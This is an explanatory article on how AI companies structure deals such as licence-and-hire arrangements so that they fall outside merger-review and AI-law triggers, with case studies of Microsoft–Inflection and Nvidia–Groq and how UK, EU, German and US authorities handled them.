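# How AI firms structure deals to fall outside legal definitions

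## What legal definitions do in merger law and AI law

A company that buys a start-up must often report the purchase to a competition authority and wait before completing it. A company that licenses the start-up's technology and hires its staff may not have to report anything, even if it ends up with much the same people and know-how. This is because merger laws apply only to deals that meet their definition of a merger, and a licence combined with job offers may not. Lawyers call it structuring when someone chooses the legal form of a deal, company or project so that it falls outside a definition while most of the substance stays the same. Structuring matters for AI because several large AI deals have gone through without ordinary merger review, and because the new AI safety laws also depend on how they define a model, a developer and a quantity of computing.

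Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, has used both forms. It agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, outright for $12.9 billion. US law ordinarily requires the parties to report a purchase of that size in advance. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, described a US Department of Justice (DOJ) inquiry into whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. With the chip start-up Groq, in December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the founder and core engineers, apparently without any filing, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an analysis by a law firm. About nine months later, Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*,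 reported that the DOJ was examining whether Nvidia had chosen that form to escape review. Neither an inquiry nor a lawful structure proves that a company meant to avoid a law, and a buyer can have ordinary reasons to want a team and a technology without the customers, debts and data centres that come with a whole company.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is the part of a law that determines whether its duties apply. It usually has four parts: the thing covered, the person covered, the measure and the threshold. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act), under which companies report deals to the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has all four. The thing covered is an acquisition of voting securities or assets. The person covered is the buyer, which under the U.S. Code must add its affiliates' holdings to its own, so it cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a purchase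 among subsidiaries. The measure is the value of everything the buyer would hold in the target after the deal, including earlier purchases. The threshold has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026.

A deal must meet every part of the definition before the duty to notify arises, so a company can avoid the duty by structuring the deal to fail just one part. Nvidia's payment to Groq was more than a hundred times the threshold, but this made no difference because FTC staff have long taken the view that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset.

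### Merger tests in the US, the UK and the EU

Under the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), the parties to an American deal worth more than $535.5 million must file whatever their size. Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, they must file only if, broadly, one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. After filing, they must wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, and either agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents. Companies reported about 2,555 transactions in the year to September 2026, according to the preliminary count in Robinson (2026), *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*.

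A filing gives the agencies notice and time. Whether the deal is lawful depends on section 7 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust statute of 1914, which prohibits acquisitions whose effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". Section 7 has no minimum deal value. The agencies can sue over an unreported deal before or after it closes, as White & Case's *A brief survey of non-reportable transaction* (2020) explains, and even when companies do file, the agencies' silence does not bar a later case. (Section 7 does still need an acquisition of stock or assets, so a licence-and-hire deal can raise an argument about definitions there as well.)

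A firm that stays outside the HSR Act gains time and privacy, though its deal can still be challenged. Those advantages are valuable because a completed merger is hard to undo, a task the FTC compares to unscrambling eggs. By the time an agency learns of an unreported deal from the press, the engineers may have been working for their new employer for months.

British merger control uses looser definitions. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal when two or more "enterprises" cease to be distinct, which happens when they come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business. It need not be a company, so a team and its know-how can in principle qualify. The lowest level of control, material influence, can exist well short of a majority stake.

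In Britain, the deal must also be large enough. Under thresholds that took effect in January 2025, a deal qualifies if the target has UK turnover above £100 million. It can also qualify under the share-of-supply test if the parties together supply or buy at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK, the deal adds to that share, and at least one of them has UK turnover above £10 million. The CMA has wide latitude in choosing the category and how to measure the share, which can be by value, volume or even the number of workers. A further test applies when one party has a 33% share and £350 million in UK turnover, and it doesn't require the businesses to overlap. Filing is voluntary, but the CMA can open a case itself, including after completion.

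The EU Merger Regulation covers a "concentration", meaning a lasting change of control over all or part of a business. Control is the possibility of exercising decisive influence, which a company can gain through a contract as well as by buying shares. If the companies' turnover is high enough, they must notify the European Commission and wait for clearance before closing the deal. The main turnover test requires combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two of the companies.

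These measures can give opposite results for the same deal. Suppose a large technology company pays $5 billion for an American start-up with sales of $20 million a year. The HSR Act applies because its test is based on the value of what the buyer gets. The deal fails the EU test because only the buyer has €250 million of European turnover, so the Commission could act only if a member state with its own jurisdiction over the deal referred it. The deal also fails the UK turnover test, so the CMA would have to rely on its other tests. Promising AI start-ups tend to have high prices and low revenue, so turnover tests miss many of them even when nobody has structured the deal to avoid those tests.

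### Rules and standards, avoidance and evasion

The $133.9 million figure is a bright-line rule, so the parties can check in advance which side of it they are on. "Substantially to lessen competition" is a standard, and applying it takes a judgement about markets and circumstances. Rules are easy to apply and obey, but a planner can also see exactly where the limit is. A standard is harder to plan around because its edge is uncertain, though that uncertainty also affects firms that are not trying to avoid it.

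Avoidance stays within the law's text, while evasion breaks the law, for example through concealment or a sham. Pricing a purchase just below the HSR threshold is avoidance, and HSF Kramer considers it lawful even if the parties chose the price only for that reason. But the law's text also includes an anti-avoidance rule, Rule 801.90 of the HSR rules. *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) requires the agencies to disregard any device that parties adopt for the purpose of avoiding the HSR Act, and to apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction". Violating this rule is therefore evasion, even though the rule's title calls it "avoidance".

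Suppose two firms each take 49% of a new company and an unrelated investor takes 2%. Because nobody holds half, the company has no parent whose size counts under the HSR rules, and because it is new, it has no balance sheet of its own. It is therefore too small to meet the test of company size and can buy a business for, say, $300 million without filing. HSF Kramer regards this as legitimate if the small investor will keep its stake, but as a device for avoiding the filing if the other two have agreed to take over the 2% later.

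In 1987 Beazer, a British construction group, bought $14.8 million of shares in the American company Koppers, just under the $15 million filing threshold. Meanwhile it formed a partnership with two financial institutions in which no partner held half, and the partnership bought more Koppers shares without filing. Beazer eventually acquired the institutions' shares under options the partners had negotiated in advance. This side agreement made the partnership a device for avoiding the filing, and an authority usually needs the parties' documents to find such an agreement. The agencies sued, and Beazer paid $760,000 to settle. Penalties can now be far higher. Robinson reports that the private-equity firm KKR faces a proposed $250 million penalty for alleged HSR filing violations.

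How much weight a deal's purpose should carry remains in dispute. In 2016 Canon bought a medical subsidiary from Toshiba through a series of steps involving a special-purpose company. The FTC alleged that the two had devised the scheme to avoid filing on time, and each paid $2.5 million. FTC staff later said the test is whether the benefit that motivates the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba had a respectable motive, since it needed the cash before its financial year ended, but it could get the cash that early only by delaying the filing.

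HSF Kramer replies that the matter cannot be so simple, and the purchase priced just under the threshold shows why. Its only benefit may be that the parties avoid filing, but if an agency disregards that motive and applies the Act to the substance of the deal, the purchase is still below the threshold. The law firm would instead look for subterfuge and a lack of economic substance, and it does not think a licence-and-hire deal alone involves either. Its reading fits the old cases well, but in all of them the buyer ended up with shares or a whole business. In early 2026, *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, from the law firm Mintz, found little public guidance or litigation on AI deals.

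### Training compute and the triggers of AI law

AI laws need a measure as well, and several use training compute: the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just under 10^25, the compute threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses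 systemic risk, and training on two trillion more tokens would exceed it.

Compute can also be calculated from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 chips. It would take more in practice because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

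Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because a developer who cuts compute to stay below one will generally end up with a less capable, and so less risky, model. The HSR Act has no such protection, because a buyer can rewrite a purchase as a licence and still get most of what it wanted.

The argument is strong for the compute a developer actually uses but weaker for the compute it must count, which is only what the law includes. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on bulk data, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew. A recital of the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The choice made little difference to the total in 2024, but it matters more now because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training.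 Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If a law leaves that stage out, a developer can make a model much more capable without increasing the compute it has to count.

A compute threshold is a model-based trigger, because it depends on a property of the model. An entity-based trigger depends on a property of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. California and New York combine the two in their definition of a large frontier developer, which requires both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates' revenue. To avoid a model-based trigger, a developer would have to change the model or how it counts the training compute. To avoid an entity-based trigger, it would most naturally rearrange which company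 owns the model and which one earns the revenue.

### Four techniques

Firms fall outside legal triggers in four main ways: they change the form of the deal, acquire less than control, divide the entity, or stay below a numerical threshold.

Firms can change the form of a deal so that it falls outside the legal definition of a covered transaction. Nvidia's licence from Groq had that effect, whether or not that was its purpose. The American agencies wrote in the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) that they had seen an "uptick" in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a market participant, including some that combine a licence with hiring.

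Taking less than control works best as a way to avoid merger review where the law defines a merger by control, as in the EU. A large company can put billions into an AI developer, become its main supplier of computing power and still argue that it does not decide how the developer runs its business. The US HSR Act does not generally require control, so buying a minority of the voting shares can require a filing. To avoid that, an investor would have to take an interest without voting rights.

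Dividing the entity can mean splitting the buyer, as Beazer did with its partnership, or splitting the target. In July 2025, for example, Google licensed technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its leaders, and within days another company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business.

Staying below a numerical threshold is the simplest of the four methods, and it can involve changing a product rather than paperwork. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links between them, which brought the chips below the limits. The slower links reduced performance, though only slightly for many uses.

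## Microsoft, Inflection and the licence-and-hire deal

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two founders of Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the company's staff. Inflection was a two-year-old Californian start-up that made Pi, a free chatbot meant as a friendly companion, and the language model it ran on. Investors, including Microsoft, had put in more than $1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. Microsoft paid for a licence to the technology rather than buying the company, and Inflection carried on with a new chief executive and almost none of its old team.

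Commentators call this a reverse acqui-hire or a quasi-merger. "Licence-and-hire deal" is a plainer name, and the remainder company is what is left of the start-up afterwards. Three European authorities looked into the Inflection deal and explained how they classified it. Their explanations make it unusually clear which parts of a merger law such a deal can fall outside.

### How the deal worked

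The fullest account is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the British authority's decision on the case. The CMA blacked out the sums, but American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, from a centre-right think tank, gives the reported ones. The deal had five parts:

1. Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft for soliciting and hiring the staff, reportedly for $30 million. This waiver had to be in place before the rest could go ahead.
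2. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees individually. About 70 accepted, as well as the two founders. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
3. Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement, for a reported $620 million.
4. Microsoft enlarged a credit line that it had already given Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could use the money.
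5. Microsoft agreed to lend some of the engineers back for a transition period, to help Inflection's new staff.

The licence had two uses. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the new recruits to be able to use what they knew without any risk of litigation, and the licence removed that risk just as the waiver removed the risk of a suit over the hiring itself. The licence fee was also the means of paying the investors. They received about 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in and kept their shares in the remainder company, according to Kazimirov (2025), in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, a working paper for the American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit that promotes competition. (Inflection had raised over a billion dollars, so $650 million could not have repaid everyone at those rates. Either some investors left money in or Inflection had cash to add.)

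If Microsoft had bought all of Inflection's shares, it would have owned the technology and could have stopped anyone else from using it. It would also have taken over Pi, its users and their data, the trademark, the customer contracts and any debts, all of which stayed with Inflection. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's user base or another trademark because it already had its own assistant, Copilot. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent", but some pointed to additional motives, which the published decision leaves out.

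What remained of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses, which it had barely begun to do before the deal. It offered its latest model to other firms, including through Microsoft's cloud service. In August 2024 it limited how many messages free users could send to Pi, to save computing power. It still owned its technology and could license it to anyone, but the people who could have kept that technology competitive now worked for Microsoft.

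### Adept and Character.AI

Adept, which was building AI agents for office work, was one of two more start-ups that made similar deals that summer. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's founders and about two-thirds of its staff. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence, and most of the fee went to Adept's investors. Adept had raised more than $400 million without releasing a product to the public.

Character.AI was in better shape, with a large, young following for its service, on which people talk to invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google because it would not release a chatbot they had built there. In August 2024 Google rehired them, hired 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees and took a non-exclusive licence. The investors were bought out at about two and a half times the share price of the 2023 funding round.

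Kazimirov sees the same result in all three cases. Each start-up had been developing its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others can build products, but after the deal it stopped competing to build them and moved towards applications. Character.AI switched to open models made by companies such as Meta. Kazimirov worries that a dominant firm can use such deals to remove a possible future rival while the start-up still formally exists, and that the firm then has less reason to take risks with what it has acquired.

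Kazimirov admits that it is much less certain whether these deals did that. Adept's prospects were doubtful anyway. Character.AI and Inflection may have concluded that they could not afford to keep up with OpenAI, and if so, without the deals they might still have failed, only more slowly. Kazimirov therefore relies on circumstantial evidence: whether the licence was exclusive, how large a premium the investors got, how close the two firms' products were and whether the buyer dropped the start-up's product. None of it can show what the start-up would have become. A plaintiff would also have to define a market, and it was not clear whether foundation models compete with search engines or complement them.

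American Action Forum reports that Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, suspects large firms may hire talent merely to keep it from rivals. The three case studies do not support this. Shazeer became a technical leader of Gemini, Google's main family of models, Inflection's team went to work on Copilot, and Adept's people started a new research lab at Amazon. American Action Forum adds that harm to consumers would be hard to show if the engineers remain free to leave. This is a better response to the charge of hoarding than to Kazimirov's concern about the loss of an independent company.

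### One deal under four merger laws

The Inflection deal could fall outside ordinary review if it did not count as a merger, or if it was too small or had too little local connection.

| Authority | Did the deal fit the definition of a merger? | Did it meet the size or local-activity test? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: CMA | Yes | Turnover test no, share-of-supply test yes | Reviewed and cleared, September 2024 |
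| EU: European Commission | Yes | No, and the referrals that could have replaced it fell away | No decision, September 2024 |
| Germany: Bundeskartellamt | Yes | Value high enough, German activity too small | Proceedings closed, November 2024 |
| US: FTC | Apparently not, on the usual reading of the HSR Act | Value far above the threshold | No filing required on that reading |

The deal's form therefore kept it out of ordinary review only in the United States. The authorities in Brussels and Bonn disregarded the form, and the deal escaped review there because Inflection was small or had little local presence. An outright purchase would have escaped review there for the same reasons.

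### Britain: a team as an enterprise

The CMA first had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise" or only some staff and assets. Merger law is not meant to cover ordinary growth, such as hiring engineers and renting servers on the open market. The UK Supreme Court set out the distinction in 2015, in a case about the ships and former crew of a bankrupt Channel ferry operator. Following that judgment, the CMA considered whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring staff and buying assets separately, and whether the difference came from those staff and assets having already worked together at Inflection.

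Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people. Each employee had resigned and accepted a separate offer, no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, and some staff had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. The CMA replied that how staff had legally moved was not decisive, because the core of the team had ended up at Microsoft. The team already shared projects, priorities and ways of working, so it could start on Microsoft's products immediately, which a group of newly hired strangers could not have done.

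Microsoft also argued that Inflection still controlled its commercial future because it owned its technology and ran Pi. In response, the CMA relied on the fact that models go out of date quickly, so the rights to one are worth little without people who can keep developing it. The agreement to lend engineers back fitted this view, since Inflection's new staff needed the old staff's help.

Microsoft also argued that Inflection's consumer and business products formed a single business, which Microsoft had not continued. But under the statute, part of a business's activities can be an enterprise, and the CMA found that the team was carrying on its consumer work inside Microsoft. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have been an enterprise even without the licence. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA's guidance had already allowed for this possibility, but the authority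 had not previously considered a deal of this kind.

This reading makes it hard to structure a deal to fall outside the definition, but it leaves employers unsure how many people they can hire from one rival before recruitment becomes a merger. The CMA said that an enterprise has no minimum size and that the answer depends on all the circumstances. Character.AI would be a harder case than Inflection, because less than a quarter of its staff moved and it kept a popular product. But those who left included many of the people who built its models, and the company stopped building its own models afterwards, so the deal looks much like the transfer of part of a business.

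The CMA still had to find that the deal was big enough to review. Inflection did not meet the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test and chose to measure share by UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. On that measure, Microsoft and Inflection had a combined share of 60 to 70%, of which Inflection's Pi had between 0 and 5 percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share, on the basis that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI since investing in it in 2019.

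Microsoft objected that employees have no share of any market and that Pi had stayed with Inflection. The CMA answered that Pi's traffic just before the deal was the best available measure of the enterprise Microsoft had absorbed. This reasoning is defensible, but it relies heavily on the CMA's discretion. Under a law with a fixed measure, such as turnover, the CMA could not have reviewed the deal.

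The CMA took jurisdiction but cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 without a longer second-phase investigation. Pi had failed to gain or hold many users, and competitors did not see its main selling point, emotional intelligence, as a threat. No potential business customer that had looked at Inflection's model saw a reason to choose it over models from better-established suppliers.

At that first stage, with some exceptions, the CMA must refer a deal for deeper investigation if it sees a realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. This is a fairly low bar, and the CMA found that the Inflection deal did not meet it. The CMA's view of Inflection deserves more weight than Kazimirov's because it had internal documents from both companies, whereas Kazimirov worked largely from press reports. The CMA's view has little bearing on Character.AI, which had the users that Pi lacked.

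The clearance also meant that no court tested the reading of "enterprise", since Microsoft had little reason to appeal against a decision it had won. The review was slow. Nobody had to notify the CMA of the deal, so its own monitoring staff had to spot it, and the formal investigation began only on 16 July, four months after the announcement. The companies' failure to answer information demands on time had paused one of the legal time limits for about a month in the spring. The engineers had been at Microsoft for nearly half a year when the CMA cleared the deal.

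### Brussels: Article 22 and the Illumina judgment

The European Commission (2024) also considered the deal a merger, which it calls a "concentration". It thought Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. It also relied on Inflection's announcement that it would move into a different activity, which made the change look structural. That part of the reasoning would be weaker if the company left behind kept selling the same product. Microsoft tried a similar argument with the UK competition authority, citing Inflection's continued operation of its chatbot, Pi.

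The Inflection deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, so the Commission could review it only if a member state asked it to. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation allows such referrals when a merger affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in the territory of the state making the request. In July 2024 the Commission invited member states to refer the deal, and seven did.

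None of this would have worked under the older understanding of Article 22, in which states referred only deals they could review themselves, unless they had no merger law. From 2021 the European Commission also encouraged states to refer deals that fell below the thresholds in their own merger laws. The test case was the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, an American cancer-testing company, for which the Commission accepted a referral in April 2021. *Illumina Grail*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that more than 100 below-threshold deals came under the policy in three years.

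On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could not accept a referral from national authorities that had no power to examine the merger under their own laws, as Macfarlanes' *Illumina Grail CJEU clips Commission's wings* explains. All seven states withdrew their requests in the Inflection case, and the Commission announced on 18 September, a day before its deadline, that it would take no decision. The Dutch authority, ACM, said it withdrew because the deal did not meet the Dutch thresholds and it had no power yet to review deals below them.

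EU member states without any merger control can still refer deals to the European Commission. The Court of Justice of the European Union has reported a ruling that upheld the Commission's acceptance of a referral from one such state, Luxembourg, of a merger between two drinks companies. Other member states can regain the ability to refer deals below their usual thresholds through a call-in power, a national rule that lets an authority demand notification of such a deal if it seems to threaten competition.

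Nine EU countries had such powers by June 2026 and another 12 were due to get them, according to Geoffrey Gray of the Irish competition authority, quoted in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026). Gray said that nearly all of the nine, apart from Italy, had called in only one merger each. Ireland also raised its filing thresholds, which from July 2026 was expected to exempt about half of the deals it had been reviewing, so most companies there may be better off overall.

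Whether a call-in can support a referral to the European Commission is disputed. In 2024 Italy called in Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an AI start-up with negligible revenue, and referred it to the Commission. EU Reporter records that the Commission found no competition concerns, but Nvidia still sued. In its court filing, quoted by Foo of Reuters, Nvidia argued that "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" breached legal certainty.

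Boyce (2026) reported in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* that the judges at the March 2026 hearing asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts. The case was still undecided in June. Gray expects that if Nvidia wins, several national authorities will review the same deal at different times.

A deal like Inflection's would now have a better chance of being referred to the European Commission than it had in September 2024. A member state with a call-in power would first have to regard the hiring as a merger under its own law and find a risk to competition. The referral would then have to be valid under the court's pending decision on Run:ai.

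### Germany: high value, few users

Germany supplements its turnover tests with a fixed transaction-value threshold to catch purchases of expensive companies with low sales. Its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany. By late 2024 the test had produced around 130 cases, mostly in technology and pharmaceuticals, according to *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*, an analysis by the German law firm Noerr.

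After the Commission dropped the Inflection case, Germany's Bundeskartellamt took it up. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) calls the hiring and the terms for using Inflection's technology a "de facto takeover" and therefore a merger. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) infers that the authority attributed the whole company's turnover to the deal because it thought the staff and agreements made up all of Inflection's competitive potential. That turnover was still too low for German merger control to apply. The price was above the €400 million threshold, but Pi had too few German users, so the authority closed the case.

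German guidance uses monthly active users as the measure for a free app like Pi, as LexBlog explains. That measure suits a deal to buy the app better than a deal to hire the people who made it. Microsoft left Pi and its users with Inflection, so the test measured the part of the business that Microsoft had not wanted. Microsoft paid for the ability to build new products that could be sold anywhere.

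Andreas Mundt, the head of the Bundeskartellamt, proposed lowering the value threshold to €300 million and counting a target's potential or future German operations. Only the second change could have affected the Inflection deal. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025) describes a narrower idea discussed in the German economics ministry, which would count growth in domestic users if it were highly probable. That test probably would not have covered the deal, because the CMA found that Pi could not keep its users. Mundt's version could cover more deals, but Noerr warns that it would make the threshold less predictable, and companies need to know before closing whether they must file.

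### The United States: no filing and no known case

The reported $650 million was more than five times the $119.5 million threshold then in force for US merger filings under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act. But the job contracts did not count as assets under the Act, and on the FTC staff's usual view, neither did the non-exclusive licence. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies and was investigating whether Microsoft had arranged the deal to avoid review. No enforcement case over the deal has become public.

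A later FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg in an interview that the agency would look into such deals generally, because companies might be structuring them to avoid filing requirements. The American Action Forum said it was unclear what would follow and suggested that the agency start with a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without suing them.

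Ferguson also blamed the previous administration, saying firms avoided review because it "was trying to block all deals". In support, American Action Forum cites research finding that 5 of the agencies' challenges between 2011 and 2019 concerned start-ups, about 2% of the total, compared with 14, or 15.2%, between 2020 and 2023. The later period starts a year before President Biden took office, and the figures don't show why any particular buyer chose a licence. But they make it plausible that some buyers wanted to avoid agencies they expected to be hostile, as well as the delay and paperwork of a filing.

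An agency that sued and won would also have trouble finding a remedy. After an ordinary merger, a court can order the buyer to sell the acquired company, but Kazimirov points out that American enforcers cannot use injunctions to restrict employees' freedom to change jobs. A court might cancel Microsoft's licence and still have no way to send the engineers back to Inflection.

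## Nvidia, Groq and the US rules on reporting licences

On 24 December 2025 the chip designer Groq announced that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia and that its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff would move there. The deal had the same main parts as Microsoft's with Inflection, but its price was more than twenty times as high. Groq's product also competed directly with Nvidia's, which gives American officials a stronger reason to ask whether such a deal should count as a purchase.

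Groq designs chips only for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer users' requests. Nvidia's general-purpose chips can also train models, but Groq's reportedly use far less energy for inference. Customers can rent time on Groq's chips through a service called GroqCloud.

Under the terms Groq published, the licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still use its technology and license it to anyone else. Groq also said that GroqCloud will keep running and that the company will stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards.

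### What Nvidia paid, and for what

The price is usually given as $20 billion, a figure that comes from a CNBC report on the day of the announcement. The total in Nvidia's own accounts is lower. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia's annual report listed $13.0 billion paid at closing and another $4.0 billion, including imputed interest, due within a year.

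Stanciuc suggests that the higher figure may include the value of the hiring arrangement. This is plausible because companies normally record pay for future work as an expense over time, not as part of a purchase price, but nobody involved has confirmed it. The $17 billion figure is safer to use. Nvidia (2026) reported in August that it still owed just under $1.0 billion of that amount, listed as "accrued purchase consideration".

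In its accounts, Nvidia assigned $2.5 billion of what it paid to technology and $14.4 billion to goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the items it can identify separately. US accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill when it acquires a business, but not when it only licenses a patent. Goodwill includes the value of acquiring a team that already works together.

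For accounting purposes, Nvidia treated the deal as the acquisition of a business and attributed about 85% of the price to something other than identifiable technology. Merger law has its own definitions, so the accounting treatment is not an admission under that law. But it is close to the British authority's view of the Inflection deal, that a team and its know-how were enough to make a business.

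Sources also differ on what Groq had been worth. In an essay on the deal, Kazimirov writes that Groq had raised $750 million a few months earlier at a valuation of about $7 billion. Stanciuc gives $3.5 billion, for an undated round in which Nvidia took part, so the two may mean different rounds. Kazimirov's figure fits the $6.9 billion that Groq announced in September 2025, and on that basis Nvidia paid about two and a half times the latest valuation. That multiple is about the same as the one Google offered Character.AI's investors, although Kazimirov calls Nvidia's premium much higher, which is true in dollars.

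### Why exclusivity matters

FTC staff treat a licence as the acquisition of an asset under the HSR Act only if it is exclusive. If a patent owner gives one company the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, the owner can no longer do those things itself, and the licensee is in much the same position as a buyer. With a non-exclusive licence, the owner in effect only promises not to sue, and can still use the invention and license it to the licensee's competitors.

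This distinction works better for a drug patent, which can keep its value for years without further work by its inventors, than for chip designs, which need constant revision. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued in March 2026 that Groq would fall behind without its key engineers, so a licence from it would be worth less to other companies. Groq might then remain free to license its technology but find few licensees. The price also suggests that other companies could not get the same value from a licence, since a company would not ordinarily pay two and a half times a start-up's entire value for a permission that its rivals can also obtain.

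HSF Kramer, which defends these deals against the charge of unlawful avoidance, accepts that a nominally non-exclusive licence can be exclusive in practice. Its example is a licensor that winds down after granting the licence and exists only on paper. Groq differs from that licensor because it still runs GroqCloud and, as Stanciuc reports, has been raising $650 million to rebuild. An authority that wanted to call the licence exclusive would need evidence that no other chip maker could make practical use of a licence from Groq. That evidence could include testimony from companies that had considered taking a licence and the number of licences Groq sells from now on.

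### The drug-patent rule of 2013

The FTC has had to deal with a gap in its licence test before. Drug companies often license a patent to a partner that will develop and sell the medicine. Some licensors began to keep the right to manufacture the medicine, though only to supply the partner. The partner still got the whole market, but it no longer had the exclusive right to make the medicine. The licence therefore failed the staff's "make, use and sell" test, and the parties did not have to file.

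In November 2013 the FTC changed the test for pharmaceutical patents. Under section 801.2(g) of the HSR rules, a company acquires an asset when it receives "all commercially significant rights" to such a patent. The rules define these as the exclusive rights to use the patent in a particular therapeutic area, or for a specific condition within one. The deal still counts as an acquisition if the licensor keeps the right to manufacture for the recipient, or to help it develop and market the product. Under the old test, a licensor could avoid reporting by keeping one right out of three, but now it would have to keep something of real commercial value, which the licensee would not want to give up.

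The industry's trade association, PhRMA, sued. It argued that the HSR Act did not let the FTC impose a filing rule on a single industry, and that the agency had not justified doing so. The FTC replied that the problem had arisen only in pharmaceuticals, which accounted for all 66 filings for exclusive patent licences that it had received over five years. A district court sided with the FTC in 2014, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in *PhRMA v. FTC* (2015). The judges found the Act unclear on whether a rule could single out one industry, and deferred to the agency's reading because it was reasonable.

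The drug rule does not cover the Groq deal, because it applies only to pharmaceutical patents and still requires exclusivity. But it suggests that the FTC could write a rule for AI, which might, for example, treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset if the licensee also hires most of the licensor's technical staff.

A rule that treated a licence and a group of employees together as "assets" would be harder to defend in court than the drug rule was. The Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes in 2024. The FTC could answer that the HSR Act expressly lets it define the Act's terms, with the DOJ's agreement, but it would still have to persuade judges that the two are assets together when neither is an asset alone. It did not have to make that argument in the drug case, because FTC staff already treated exclusive patent rights as assets.

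### What the government would have to prove

Without a new rule, the authorities would have to rely on Rule 801.90, the anti-avoidance rule. They would have to prove both that Nvidia and Groq chose their structure to avoid or delay a filing and that the parties had to report the underlying deal. FTC staff accept that intent to avoid review is not enough by itself.

To judge the purpose of a deal's structure, FTC staff use a "but for" test, which asks whether the parties would have chosen the same form if they had not had to file and wait. The answer depends on which advantages Nvidia wanted from a licence. It may not have wanted GroqCloud, the customer contracts or the liabilities. A licence would leave all of those with Groq even if the HSR Act did not exist, so choosing one for that reason would not be an attempt to avoid filing.

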